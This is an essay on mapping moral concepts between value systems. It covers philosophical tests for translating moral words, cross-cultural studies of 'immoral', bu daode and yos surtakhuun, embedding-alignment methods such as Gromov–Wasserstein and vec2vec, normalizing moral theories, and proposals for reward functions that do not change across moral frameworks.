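When World Values Survey interviewers ask whether divorce is justifiable, they rely on translators to find the right word for "justifiable" in each language. A mapping between value systems also depends on translation. Anyone who pairs a foreign word with "wrong" needs a reason to think it means wrong rather than illegal, rude or unlucky. Some philosophers look for that reason in what people do with the word, and others look at which acts people apply it to. If what people do with the word is enough, a mapping can pair the moral concepts of two groups that agree on hardly any verdicts. Otherwise, the groups must share some verdicts before anyone can build the mapping.

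### Hare's missionary

In *The Language of Morals* (1952), the philosopher R. M. Hare imagined a missionary who lands on an island of cannibals with a phrasebook that translates one of their words as "good". The missionary calls people good if they are meek and gentle. The islanders apply their word to strong, fearless people who have taken unusually many scalps. If a word's meaning were just the set of things it applies to, the phrasebook would be wrong. The two sides would also have nothing to argue about, because the missionary would be talking about gentleness and the islanders about success in war.

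Hare thought the phrasebook was right to translate the islanders' word as "good", because the islanders and the missionary both use their words to commend. An islander who came to believe that gentle people are good, in his own sense of the word, would have to admire different neighbours and raise his children differently, so the missionary and the islanders really do disagree.

This test suits a relational target because a translation can be correct even if two groups apply their words to entirely different people. But commending connects a word with behaviour that an outsider can observe, such as praise and imitation, rather than with another value, so it anchors the translation. Someone could translate the islanders' "good" as the English "bad" and still preserve every conflict among their values, but would then have to explain why the islanders praise people they call bad and want to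 be like them.

Commending is also too broad to pick out morality. People commend knives, wines and goalkeepers, so a word of praise might mean that someone is skilful or well brought up rather than morally good.

### Davidson's interpreter

The philosopher Donald Davidson asked how anyone could understand a foreign language without a phrasebook. An interpreter can observe which sentences people accept in which circumstances. But what people accept depends both on what the sentences mean and on what they believe, and the interpreter knows neither. If speakers shout a certain word whenever a rabbit runs past, it could mean "rabbit", or it could mean "wolf" and they could be wrong every time. Davidson concluded that the interpreter has to assume that people are mostly right, judged by the interpreter's own beliefs. Disagreement then makes sense only against a background of agreement. If most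 of what someone seemed to believe about rabbits were false, we would have no reason to think that her beliefs were about rabbits.

Davidson later extended this view to values. One argument for this starts from the common idea that moral claims don't follow from facts alone. If so, translating the islanders' moral sentences as false would not let an interpreter translate more of their factual sentences as true. An interpreter who wants them to be right as often as possible should therefore look for moral agreement too.

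On this view, translation starts from shared content. If the islanders apply a word mainly to people who take scalps, "fierce" may be a better translation than "good". But an interpreter who uses her own morality as the standard will find that the islanders share much of it, so the agreement she finds is not independent evidence of shared values. Davidson's argument also requires only broad agreement, not agreement about any particular act. The missionary and the islanders could disagree about scalps if they agreed about feeding children and returning favours, and the anthropological evidence on cooperation suggests that they probably would agree about those. They could also agree about some relations, such as the conflict between courage and caution, although relations alone wouldn't show which of the islanders' words means courage.

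### Moral Twin Earth

In 1975, the philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like Earth except that its lakes contain a different liquid, which looks and tastes like water. He argued that "water" on Twin Earth refers to that other liquid, because that is what its speakers have always dealt with. If someone on Earth says that water is H₂O and someone on Twin Earth says that it isn't, both are right. Some philosophers who believe in moral facts, notably Richard Boyd, similarly proposed that "good" refers to whatever property has regulated people's use of the word.

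Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons replied in the early 1990s with a thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth. People on Earth and Moral Twin Earth both use "good" and "right" to judge acts and decide what to do. On Earth, their use of these words depends on which acts have the best consequences, while on Moral Twin Earth it depends on certain duties that hold whatever the consequences. Boyd's theory implies that the two populations are talking about different properties. An Earthling who says it is right to lie to save five lives and a Twin Earthling who says it is wrong could then both be correct, as with water. Horgan and Timmons expected most people to see a real disagreement instead. If they are right, the property that regulates a moral word doesn't settle its meaning, and the word's use in guiding conduct matters more.

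This favours matching words by what people do with them, though less strongly than it may seem. Horgan and Timmons stipulate that the words guide conduct on both planets, but a translator would have to find that out. The two moralities would also agree about most ordinary thefts and cruelties, so Davidson could accept that the two populations disagree about the rest. The example does not show that moral words refer to nothing. In *Good on Twin Earth*, Geoffrey Sayre-McCord argues that moral words, like "water", seem to refer to something and resist definition, but he denies that they stand for natural kinds.

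### Whether a word's role determines which acts it picks out

*Conceptual role semantics* explains a word's meaning by its use in thought and speech. Chrisman's *Conceptual Role Accounts of Meaning in Metaethics* describes this use as a role in a web of connected meanings, through which people talk about the world and what to do in it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics*, many philosophers see this approach as the main rival to theories such as Davidson's, which start from truth and reference.

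Ralph Wedgwood applied the approach to morality in *Conceptual role semantics for moral terms* (2001). He argues that a moral term gets its meaning from its role in practical reasoning, the reasoning by which people decide what to do. A Hart who judges that telling the grandmother about the cousin's lost job is better than keeping quiet is committed to preferring to tell her. Wedgwood holds that this role also determines what the term refers to. Roughly, one act is better than another exactly when it is correct to prefer it. Two words with the same role must then refer to the same thing, even if people apply them differently, so either the missionary or the islanders must be making mistakes.

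Wedgwood's account would support a relational target more than the others would, because a translator could match words by role, and their role would determine their content. But the translator would learn only that both words refer to the acts it is correct to prefer, not which acts those are. Schroeter and Schroeter (2003), in *A slim semantics for thin moral terms?*, object that Wedgwood "cannot get so much for so little". They argue that, on one reading of the theory, a word's role in guiding action does not justify the claim that the word refers to a normative property.

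In *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017), Matti Eklund asked what would follow if a word's normative role didn't determine which acts it refers to. Eklund's *Reply to Bykvist and Olson* (2019) restates the scenario as one in which a community's concepts have the same normative roles as ours but apply to different things. Eklund calls such pairs of concepts *conflicting alternatives* in *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts* (2026). Suppose that "right" guides the conduct of both families in the same way, but refers to acts that put honesty first when a Hart uses it and to acts that put loyalty first when a Moya does. Then a Hart who says it is right to tell the grandmother and a Moya who says it isn't are both speaking truly. Asking which concept is the right one to use doesn't help, because each family will understand "right" in its own sense and approve of its own concept.

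Eklund argues that anyone who thinks reality itself favours some ways of acting has to rule out the possibility of such communities, for instance by showing, as Wedgwood tries to, that a concept's role can determine what it refers to. Eklund does not insist that such communities are possible, and accepts that there are doubts about the idea of a normative role, which the book explains only loosely, in terms of guiding action and motivation.

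If conflicting alternatives are possible, a mapping could perfectly match the Harts' words to the Moyas' by role, and an assistant could use it to explain each family to the other. But if a Hart said something true about what is right, the assistant couldn't repeat it to a Moya, because it might be false in the Moya's sense of "right".

### Good, bad and fair

The linguist Anna Wierzbicka has spent decades looking for simple meanings that people can express in every language. Her list of about 65 includes GOOD and BAD but not "right", "wrong" or "moral". Berniūnas (2019), in *Mongolian yos surtakhuun and WEIRD “morality”*, cites her observation that many languages have no words for these last three ideas. If she is right about GOOD and BAD, translators can start from those two concepts in any language, but they will learn little from them about which acts people consider good.

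"Fair" is much harder to translate. German speakers have borrowed the English word, while French speakers have to choose between *juste*, which can also mean "just" or "correct", and the more formal *équitable*. A child who gets the smaller slice of cake would complain that it isn't fair, but would probably not call it unjust. Wierzbicka connects the word with an idea in English-speaking cultures that people who do things together should follow rules that apply to all of them, as players do in a game. A translator who uses the local word for "just" may keep the disapproval but lose the connection with rules among equals. Even English speakers can mean either equality or proportionality by "fair".

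### How to say "immoral" in Chinese

Dictionaries translate "immoral" into Chinese as *bu daode*. In *Immorality East and West* (2015), Buchtel, Guan and colleagues checked this with 47 bilingual students in Hong Kong. Of the 16 who had to supply their own translation, 15 wrote *bu daode*. The other 31 could choose between *bu daode* and a word closer to "evil", and all of them chose *bu daode*.

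Buchtel and colleagues asked about 600 students in five cities to complete the sentence "That person is really immoral. For example, he/she…". Killing was one of the ten most common kinds of example in Vancouver and Melbourne, but students in Shanghai and Beijing almost never mentioned it. In Shanghai, the most common examples were littering and spitting in the street.

In a second study, 480 students sorted 26 behaviours into three groups: immoral, wrong but not best described as immoral, and not wrong. Seventy per cent of the Beijing students classed spitting in the street as immoral, compared with 11 per cent of the Western students. For killing, the figures were 42 and 81 per cent. The other 58 per cent of the Beijing students also considered killing wrong, but didn't think "immoral" was the best word for it.

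In the third study, 128 Americans and 315 mainland Chinese sorted the same behaviours and also rated how harmful and how uncivilised each one was. The table shows how closely the three judgments matched across the 26 behaviours in each country.

| Correlation between | United States | Mainland China |
|---|---|---|
| Immoral and harmful | 0.92 | 0.27 |
| Immoral and uncivilised | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Harmful and uncivilised | 0.80 | 0.15 |

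If we pair each English word with its Chinese translation, the relation between "immoral" and "uncivilised" remains and the other two mostly disappear. All these figures are uncertain because they come from only 26 behaviours, but for those two relations, the two countries' 95 per cent confidence intervals don't overlap. The Chinese participants did consider killing harmful, and the two groups largely agreed about which behaviours were harmful, with a correlation of 0.80 between their average ratings.

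The relation that survives is less similar than it looks, because the two groups' ratings of how uncivilised the behaviours were correlated at only 0.14. Americans tended to rate the most harmful acts as the most uncivilised, while the Chinese participants didn't. The two words remain strongly correlated after translation, but people in each country apply them to different acts, which a researcher who compared only the correlations would miss.

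Dranseika, Berniūnas and Silius (2018), in *Immorality and Bu Daode, Unculturedness and Bu Wenming*, looked for a better Chinese translation of "immoral". They asked people for at least five examples of behaviour that fits a given word, then compared the ten most common examples for each of three Chinese terms with the ten that Americans most often gave for "immoral". Each list came from 52 to 60 people.

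| Chinese term | Usual translation | Most common examples | Examples shared with the American list |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bu daode* | Immoral | Being loud, littering, spitting | 2 |
| *Bu lunli* | Unethical | Insulting people, fighting | 2 |
| *Bu hefa* | Illegal | Stealing, rape, killing | 4 |

If we matched words only by the acts they apply to, these examples would lead us to translate "immoral" with the Chinese word for "illegal", which people use for a different purpose. A government can make an act legal by changing the law, but few English speakers think it can make an act moral that way. Hare and Wedgwood would have a good reason to reject that translation, although their tests don't show that *bu daode* is the right one.

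Dranseika and colleagues argue that a translation should preserve the relations between concepts, and *bu daode* fails this test as well as a translation of "immoral". In English, the lists of the ten most common examples of "immoral" and "uncultured" behaviour share only one item, stealing. The corresponding Chinese lists, for *bu daode* and *bu wenming*, share seven. English speakers can use "immoral" to separate serious wrongs from bad manners, but Chinese speakers can't easily use *bu daode* this way. Dranseika and colleagues suggest that the English word combines three concerns that Chinese speakers express more separately: behaviour in public, duties within families and other close relationships, and respect for the law.

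A mapping could pair "immoral" with a different Chinese word for each kind of act, such as *bu hefa* for murder and *bu lunli* for adultery. Chinese readers would find each description more natural, but the mapping would lose the English speaker's idea that murder and adultery are wrong in the same way.

Chinese speakers may also use *bu daode* for different purposes than English speakers use "immoral". Buchtel and colleagues point to Confucian ethics, in which people develop a good character through courteous everyday behaviour. Chinese thinkers have traditionally left serious crimes to the law. In a later commentary, *Moral disciplining provides a satisfying explanation for Chinese lay concepts of immorality*, Buchtel (2023) writes that the Chinese word is more about a coarse character, while people call violent and harmful acts criminal. However, Buchtel and colleagues also cite a 2013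 study that used the same Chinese translation of "moral" and found that strong moral convictions predicted support for shunning people in both China and the United States. They admit that it would be strange for people to shun a murderer less than someone who spits, but their own studies didn't test whether people do.

The mapping can also vary within one language. Hong Kong students answered in Chinese when asked about an immoral person, yet the kinds of example they gave matched those from Melbourne (r = 0.58) much better than those from Shanghai (r = 0.15). In the second study, 75 per cent of the Hong Kong students called killing *bu daode*. An assistant that chose its moral concepts based on the language of the conversation would misunderstand many of these students.

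The studies behind these lists tested which wrongs a word describes, not how seriously people take them, so it would be a worse mistake to infer that people in Beijing object more to spitting than to murder. In *Beyond the moral domain* (Berniūnas, Silius and Dranseika, 2020), Chinese participants who evaluated different kinds of transgression strongly condemned harm and unfairness as well as other violations.

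### A newly coined word in Mongolian

According to Berniūnas, Mongolian had no equivalent of "morality" before the Soviet era. Mongolians then coined *yos surtakhuun* from two older concepts to translate the European idea, which had reached them through Russian. *Yos* covers rules, customs and etiquette, or the proper Mongolian way of doing things, and *surtakhuun* means roughly "what people have learned". The term is now common in everyday speech.

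Berniūnas asked 95 Mongolians, mostly students, to list examples of moral or immoral behaviour. Of those who listed moral behaviour, 41 per cent mentioned respect, and of those who listed immoral behaviour, 33 per cent mentioned disrespect. Lying was among the next most common immoral behaviours, at 16 per cent, and only two people mentioned killing. Four of the 17 most common immoral behaviours also appeared in a list of the same length from Americans, and six appeared in one from Chinese participants.

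Lying is on both the Mongolian and the American lists, but the reasons may differ. A Mongolian friend of Berniūnas explained that lying to someone shows disrespect. If other Mongolians agree, translating their word for lying as the English one still conveys that lying is wrong but may lose the connection to respect. An assistant that missed this connection could misjudge a polite untruth that spares an elder embarrassment.

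These lists had about three items each, and people wrote them at the end of a longer questionnaire. They show what the word brings to mind rather than everything people condemn. *Are there different moral domains?* (Berniūnas, Dranseika and Sousa, 2016) used a test that didn't depend on the word. An act counted as a moral violation when people thought it wrong even if an authority permitted it and wherever it happened. By this standard, Mongolians treated breaches of all five of Haidt's foundations, including care and fairness, as moral violations.

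The contrast weakens the philosopher Edouard Machery's argument that if the distinction between moral and other norms were basic to human thought, every language would have words for it, as every language does for good and bad. Mongolians rarely list killing under a word that their dictionaries translate as "immoral", yet they treat harm as wrong even when the authorities permit it. A mapping between moralities would be more reliable if researchers based it on such judgments rather than on dictionary entries.

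### Word meanings in 41 languages

Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan compared 1,010 meanings across 41 languages to find out how closely ordinary words correspond (*Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, 2020). They represented each word by a *word embedding*, a list of numbers that a program learns from the contexts in which the word appears in Wikipedia. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar numbers.

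For a meaning c and two languages, they took the 100 words closest to c in the first language and translated them into the second. They then checked whether the words closest to c in one language were also the closest in the other. If s₁(c, n) is the similarity between c and a neighbouring word n in the first language, and s₂(c, n) is the similarity between their translations, the score in one direction is

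a₁→₂(c) = corr(s₁(c, n), s₂(c, n)) over the 100 neighbours n

The final score averages both directions. The method is close to representational similarity analysis, applied to one row of the table at a time. In English, "beautiful" has a similarity of 0.55 to "colourful" and 0.51 to "delicate", but the French *beau* has similarities of only 0.22 and 0.20 to the French translations of those words. Its closest neighbours include the words for "brother" and "father", probably because *beau-frère* means "brother-in-law" and *beau-père* means "father-in-law".

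Thompson and colleagues compared their scores with people's ratings of how similar translated words are. The correlation was 0.33 for 201 Dutch and English pairs and 0.29 for 192 Japanese and English pairs, so the method captures only part of what people mean by a good translation. Even when they compared two collections of English text, the average score was only 0.53.

Words for numbers, time and close relatives had the highest scores, between 0.49 and 0.84. Thompson and colleagues attribute this to how tightly these words are organised. A few distinctions, such as sex and generation, are enough to place "mother", "son" and "aunt". "Emotions and values" ranked only about fifteenth of 21 subject areas, below food, animals and the body. If the explanation is right, shared relations can make words easy to translate, but the vocabulary of values has too few of them. The ranking is weak evidence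 about moral words, because the category also contains many words for feelings.

Thompson and colleagues found that languages generally had more similar word meanings when their speakers had more similar cultures, even after controlling for geography and the languages' history. For emotion words, however, they found no significant link with cultural similarity. A translator therefore can't assume that neighbouring or similar cultures will have matching words for what people feel and value.

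Thompson and colleagues also found that concrete words didn't correspond better across languages than abstract ones. Lewis and colleagues (2023), in *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, used texts in 35 languages and found that concrete words did correspond better. If they are right, moral words should be among the harder ones to translate, since most are abstract. Lewis and colleagues also found that meanings varied less within a subject area than between areas. Relations among moral words might therefore translate better than the relations between morality and law or manners, which would fit the Chinese evidence if morality, law and manners count as separate areas.

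Neither kind of relation is enough to show whether a word expresses approval. Opposites such as "good" and "bad" often appear in the same contexts, so their embeddings can be similar. In an example from Thompson and colleagues, "impressed" is clearly positive in English, but its Italian translation, *impressionato*, is more negative. Algorithms that match whole vocabularies by the similarity of their embeddings may therefore pair two words that share a topic even though one expresses approval and the other disapproval.

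## Computing a map between two value systems

A developer could use a program to find the mapping between two value systems instead of relying on dictionaries and bilingual students. The program would have to match the concepts in one system to those in the other. It would then have to compare how strongly the two groups hold their views, to determine whether one group's strong objection outweighs the other's mild preference. Researchers have worked on both problems, though mostly outside ethics.

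### Matching concepts from known pairs

Matching is easiest when someone already knows some of the pairs. The program uses Procrustes alignment to line up the known pairs on the two maps, then matches every other concept with its nearest neighbour on the other map. Enough known pairs also prevent an inversion.

Most tests of this method use word embeddings from two languages. *Gromov-Wasserstein Alignment of Word Embedding Spaces* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) reports results for a program that started from 5,000 known word pairs. The program's first choice was correct for 81 per cent of the test words when translating from English into Spanish, but only 52 per cent into Russian.

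### Matching with no known pairs

If nobody knows any pairs, the program has only the two tables of distances. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's solution is to choose the pairing that makes the distances inside one system most like the distances inside the other. They do this by minimising the *Gromov–Wasserstein distance*:

GW(D, D′) = min_Γ Σ_ijkl (D_ij − D′_kl)² Γ_ik Γ_jl

Here D_ij is the distance between concepts i and j in the first system, D′_kl is the distance between concepts k and l in the second, and Γ_ik is the share of concept i that the program assigns to concept k. The formula only uses distances between concepts in the same system, so the program needs no shared labels.

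Suppose the first system contains honesty, loyalty and courtesy, and the second contains three words, p, q and r, that the developer can't read.

| First system | Distance | Second system | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty and loyalty | 5 | p and r | 6 |
| Honesty and courtesy | 4 | q and r | 5 |
| Loyalty and courtesy | 2 | p and q | 2 |

If honesty goes with r, loyalty with p and courtesy with q, the squared gaps add up to (5 − 6)² + (4 − 5)² + (2 − 2)² = 2. There are six one-to-one pairings, and this one has the lowest total. (The full formula multiplies all six totals by the same constant.)

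| Honesty | Loyalty | Courtesy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | p | q | 2 |
| r | q | p | 4 |
| p | r | q | 14 |
| q | r | p | 20 |
| p | q | r | 22 |
| q | p | r | 26 |

Now suppose that courtesy is as far from honesty as loyalty is, so both distances are 5. The two best pairings then each have a total of 1. The program can still pair honesty with r, but it can't determine which of the other two values matches loyalty and which matches courtesy, even though the three distances in the second system all differ. One known pair, such as loyalty and p, would be enough to choose between the two pairings.

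A program can easily try six pairings, but ten concepts already have about 3.6 million. Programs therefore start from a guess and improve it step by step, but they can get stuck on a wrong pairing that no small change improves.

### Translating words without a dictionary

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's method used no known pairs and translated 82 per cent of the English test words correctly into Spanish, slightly more than the program with 5,000 pairs. For Russian, it translated 45 per cent correctly. They note that the test was fairly easy, because most of the languages were closely related and the embeddings came from Wikipedia, which covers similar topics in each language. On a harder set of embeddings, the method's accuracy was 49 per cent for Italian and 18 per cent for Finnish.

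The method assumes that the two languages have nearly the same shape. Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018), in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, found that this is often false. They linked common English nouns to their nearest neighbours, did the same with the German translations, and got two different networks. With Spanish, the networks matched in only one of ten random samples of nouns. They then compared a leading program that used no known word pairs with a version that treated identically spelled words as known pairs. The table shows the percentage of English words that each version translated correctly.

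| Target language | No known pairs | Identically spelled words as pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 81.9 | 82.6 |
| Polish | 46.8 | 52.6 |
| Turkish | 32.7 | 39.2 |
| Greek | 0.1 | 43.0 |
| Estonian | 0.0 | 31.5 |
| Finnish | 0.1 | 28.0 |

Part of the problem was the search rather than the languages. About one random start in ten brought Greek, Estonian and Finnish up to the level of Turkish. Li, Luo and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple and Effective Approach to Robust Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, also blame poor starting guesses for the complete failure of such programs on many distant pairs, including English and Japanese.

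Differences in shape can also come from poor data. In *Are All Good Word Vector Spaces Isomorphic?* (2020), Vulić, Ruder and Søgaard attribute most of the variation between language pairs to how much text the embeddings were trained on and for how long. When they cut the Spanish text down to the size available for a small language, Spanish became as hard to match with English as Quechua is. Differences between the languages still mattered, but less than earlier work had suggested. Similarly, surveying too few people could make a group's values seem to have a very different structure from another group's.

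### Translating between models and matching colours

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced vec2vec, a program that matched far larger collections without any known pairs. It works with models that turn whole passages of text into lists of numbers. Two such models give the same passage quite different numbers. Vec2vec learned to translate one model's numbers into the other's from a million passages processed by one model and a million different passages processed by the other. Its training rewarded translations that looked like the other model's real output, returned to the original when translated back, and preserved the similarities between passages.

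The researchers then compared vec2vec's translation of each passage with 8,192 candidates. The closest candidate was the right one in 82 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the models. Gromov–Wasserstein matching did little better than chance when the models came from different families. On medical records, which were unlike the training passages, vec2vec's accuracy fell as low as 1 per cent for some pairs of models.

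Value questionnaires have far too few items for this approach. In tests by Jha and colleagues, vec2vec was 1 per cent accurate with only 10,000 passages from one of the two models, and 81 per cent accurate with 50,000. A developer could collect that many moral statements from each of two traditions. But the test passages all came from the same English source, whereas two traditions may write about different things.

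In *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024) used 93 colours, which is closer to the number of values in a list. People with typical colour vision and people with red-green colour blindness rated how different pairs of colours looked, and the researchers averaged each group's ratings into a table. They obtained similar tables from two language models and two standard formulas for colour difference, then matched each table with the typical-vision group's. Random matching would pair about 1 per cent of the colours correctly.

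| Compared with people with typical vision | Correlation between tables | Colours matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB colour formula | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB colour formula | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| Colour-blind people | 0.57 | 7.5% |

The correlation for the LAB formula is almost as high as that for GPT-4, but hardly any of its colours match. Two moralities could likewise have strongly correlated tables and still be impossible to pair without labels. But a low matching rate doesn't prove that two structures have nothing in common. Most of GPT-3.5's errors paired a colour with a similar one, and the matching rate counts these as complete failures.

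Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, matched colours across groups of people with typical vision, without using labels. This study also used group averages, and a University of Tokyo press release quotes the team as saying it could not address individual differences. An assistant would need to match the values of individuals, whose answers are much noisier.

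### Why moral concepts would be harder

No one seems to have published an attempt to match moral concepts using the Gromov–Wasserstein method. The closest work may be *Correspondence of high-dimensional emotion structures elicited by video clips* (2025), which uses the method to compare people's emotional responses to videos with those of language models that can process video.

Such an attempt could go badly wrong with Schwartz's circle. If the ten values were evenly spaced, 20 pairings would fit perfectly, because the program could rotate the circle by any number of places and also flip it. Real values are not evenly spaced, but the irregularities may be too small to reveal the right pairing. Rudnev and colleagues reported average correlations among the four higher-order values, and swapping every value with its opposite changes none of these correlations by more than 0.01. Sampling error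 in a group of 200 people is typically much larger than that. A program that compared two such samples without labels could therefore easily pair one country's openness to change with another's conservation.

The formula also requires the program to match every concept to something. If it compared Iranian values with the five moral foundations, it would have to match *Qeirat* to at least one foundation, even though none may correspond to it. But the program can divide a concept among several matches, which would suit the English "immoral" because it has several Chinese counterparts.

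There is also little reason to do without known pairs when mapping values. Three well-placed pairs are enough to fix a flat map, and even identically spelled words were enough to make the translation into Greek and Finnish work. Checking a few pairs carefully, for instance by asking people in both cultures to judge the same acts, would be more sensible than hoping a program can recover them from distances.

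### Putting two scales together

Even a perfect matching of concepts doesn't show how to weigh one system's judgments against another's. The philosophers MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, study this problem for someone who is unsure which moral theory is right. One proposal is to choose the option with the highest expected value:

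V(o) = Σ_T p(T) v_T(o)

Here p(T) is the probability the person assigns to theory T being true, and v_T(o) is the strength of the reasons for option o according to T. But each theory has its own units. Total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, favours halving average wellbeing if that quadruples the population, while average utilitarianism forbids it. Nothing in either theory determines whether its verdict matters more than the other's. The same problem arises when an assistant has to combine the preferences of two people or groups.

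Suppose that theories X and Y are equally likely and give the scores below to options a, b and c. The raw scores favour c, but only because X happens to use larger numbers. *Variance normalisation* puts both theories on a common scale by subtracting each theory's average score and dividing by its standard deviation σ:

z_T(o) = (v_T(o) − mean_T) / σ_T

X has a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 5.89, and Y has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.41.

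| Option | X | Y | Raw sum | X, normalised | Y, normalised | Normalised sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.36 | −0.71 | −2.07 |
| b | 10 | 3 | 13 | 0.34 | 1.41 | 1.75 |
| c | 14 | 0 | 14 | 1.02 | −0.71 | 0.31 |

Option b now wins. It is Y's clear favourite, and X rates it nearly as high as c.

MacAskill and colleagues defend variance normalisation with a principle of "equal say", on which theories that are equally likely to be true should have equal influence. They argue that a simpler method, which gives every theory the same distance between its best and worst options, violates this principle. In their example, Sophie is 99 per cent confident in a utilitarian theory whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She gives the other 1 per cent to a theory that forbids all lying. The simpler method makes a lie as bad on the second theory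 as ten billion lives of agony are on the first, so Sophie may not lie to a murderer to save her family. Variance normalisation gives the second theory less weight, because that theory divides almost all options into two groups and so its variance is large relative to its range.

They also offer two mathematical arguments for variance normalisation. First, if a theory's influence is its distance from a theory that is indifferent between all options, then theories with equal influence have equal standard deviations. This holds for straight-line distance, but other measures of distance lead to other methods. Second, variance normalisation gives every theory the same expected benefit from a small increase in its probability.

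### How the list of options changes the answer

Suppose we add an option d, which X scores at 0 and Y at −30. Nobody would choose it, but it increases Y's standard deviation from 1.41 to 13.48, so Y's preference for b over c now counts for much less. The normalised sums become 1.37 for b and 1.80 for c, and c wins. Anyone who wanted c to win could therefore add a terrible option.

Other ways of normalising have the same weakness. According to the online essay *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, if a method respects unanimous preferences and doesn't let one theory dictate the result, then the result depends on irrelevant options. Such methods also reward lying, so an assistant that used one would give people a reason to misreport how strongly they feel.

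MacAskill and colleagues accept that normalising over one list of options at a time can fail. Suppose someone gives theories R, S and T probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. R prefers C to B to A, S prefers A to C to B, and T prefers B to A to C. With only two options on the list, normalisation removes all information about how strongly each theory prefers one to the other, so the person chooses the option whose supporting theories have the higher combined probability. The person therefore chooses B over A, C over B, and A over C.

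MacAskill and colleagues' solution is to normalise over all the options a person might ever face, weighted by how likely each one was before the person had any evidence. Adding d to today's list then changes nothing, and a theory can treat some decisions as more important than others. But nobody knows this distribution. They reply that they are describing what makes a choice correct rather than giving people a procedure. An assistant needs a procedure, so its developers would have to choose the distribution.

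They would also have to accept the principle of equal say, which is a moral claim and can't be derived from relations among values. One could object that some theories imply more is at stake than others do, and that a theory can't be treated unfairly. The fairness argument is stronger when the scores belong to people, but equal say still gives someone who hardly cares about any of the options as much influence as someone who cares deeply.

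### When two systems describe the world differently

Comparing scales assumes that both systems evaluate the same options. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) considers what happens when an agent replaces its model of the world and its goal no longer refers to anything in the new model. For example, an agent with a goal about the movement of atoms might adopt a quantum model with no clearly defined atoms.

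de Blanc's solution is to find a map φ from states of the new model to states of the old one. If U gives the value of each old state, then U(φ(s)) gives the value of a new state s. To find φ, the program also looks for a map ψ in the other direction, so that each model can predict the other's behaviour. For every action x, it tries to make

T₁ˣ ≈ ψ T₀ˣ φ and T₀ˣ ≈ φ T₁ˣ ψ

where T₀ˣ and T₁ˣ describe what the action does in the old and new models. It also tries to make corresponding states produce the same observations.

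In de Blanc's example, an agent wants to stand at the right end of a corridor that it believes has four positions, and then learns that there are five. It can move left or right and see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. In the best of ten runs, the program matched the ends with the ends and matched the new middle position about equally to the two old inner positions, so the agent still wants to stand at the right end. If its goal had been the second position from the left, it would now give that position a value of 1 and the middle one a value of about 0.5.

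Both models have the same actions and observations, and these anchors keep the map from reversing the corridor. People from different moral traditions also share a physical world, so a developer could anchor a map between their values in acts they can all observe, such as feeding a child or breaking a promise. However, de Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it works only for models with a finite number of states and would take too much computation for large ones.

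Applying it to morality would also require assuming that different moral traditions describe the same moral facts, because de Blanc expects the old and new models to resemble each other only on the grounds that both describe the same reality. In slides, Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher then at Oxford, compares moralities based on honour, religion, law and utility, and notes that they share many conclusions but have incompatible concepts (Armstrong, in *"Generalised" models*). His example of underdefined preferences is a Croatian in the 1980s who is both a communist and a Yugoslav nationalist. This person could be loyal to Croatia, communism and Yugoslavia at once while Yugoslavia existed, but after it broke up, even a perfect record of those preferences might not have shown which loyalty should come first.

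## Proposals to make moral judgements invariant across value systems

A developer who can't find a fair common scale for two moralities might look for judgments that stay the same whichever morality people start from. An AI could then follow those judgments without taking sides. Most people accept that a verdict shouldn't change when someone describes the same case in different words. The claim that a verdict, or anything else, should stay the same when the moral system changes is much more controversial.

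### Moral frameworks as coordinates

The online essay *Moral gauge theory* proposes that the reward function, which scores an AI's answers during training, should depend only on what stays the same from one moral framework to the next. Utilitarians and their opponents may score an act differently, just as two maps of a village may give the church different coordinates because one has north at the top and the other has east. The distance from the church to the bridge is still the same on both maps.

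The author worries that an AI trained on people's ratings will behave well in familiar situations and badly in new ones. The essay borrows a thought experiment in which an image classifier sees mostly cows in pastures and camels in deserts. The classifier learns to call green landscapes cows, so it fails when a cow stands on a beach. A classifier that relied on the animal's shape, which doesn't depend on the background, would do better. The author hopes that a reward that doesn't depend on the moral framework would also keep working in new situations. However, people can check whether a picture contains a cow, while nobody has a similar way to check which parts of utilitarianism correspond to the animal and which to the background. The author accepts that morality lacks such measurable feedback.

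People may also use different standards in different situations, so the author adds a connecting field, called a *gauge field*, to convert between them. Suppose that a judge scores the wrongness of lies out of 10 and of thefts out of 100. A lie that scores 6 and a theft that scores 60 are equally bad, because the conversion rate is 10 and 60 − 10 × 6 = 0. If the judge starts scoring thefts out of 1,000, the theft scores 600, the rate becomes 100 and the difference is still 0. In general, the comparison between situations x and y is

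φ(y) − U(x, y) φ(x)

where φ is the score and U is the conversion rate. If someone multiplies the scores at x by g(x) and those at y by g(y), then U changes to g(y) U(x, y) / g(x), and the whole comparison is simply multiplied by g(y). Two acts that were equally bad remain equally bad.

The essay's worked example comes from electromagnetism, where φ is like an arrow with a length and a direction. A change of framework turns the arrow but doesn't change its length, so the squared length |φ|² is an invariant. The squared length would be a disastrous moral reward. If good acts have positive scores and bad acts have negative ones, a half-turn multiplies every score by −1. Saving a child, at 10, and torturing one, at −10, both have a squared length of 100. An AI could learn from this number that both acts matter a great deal, but not which one to do. The essay does not specify which changes of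 framework to allow, but ruling out the half-turn requires an anchor that fixes which direction is good.

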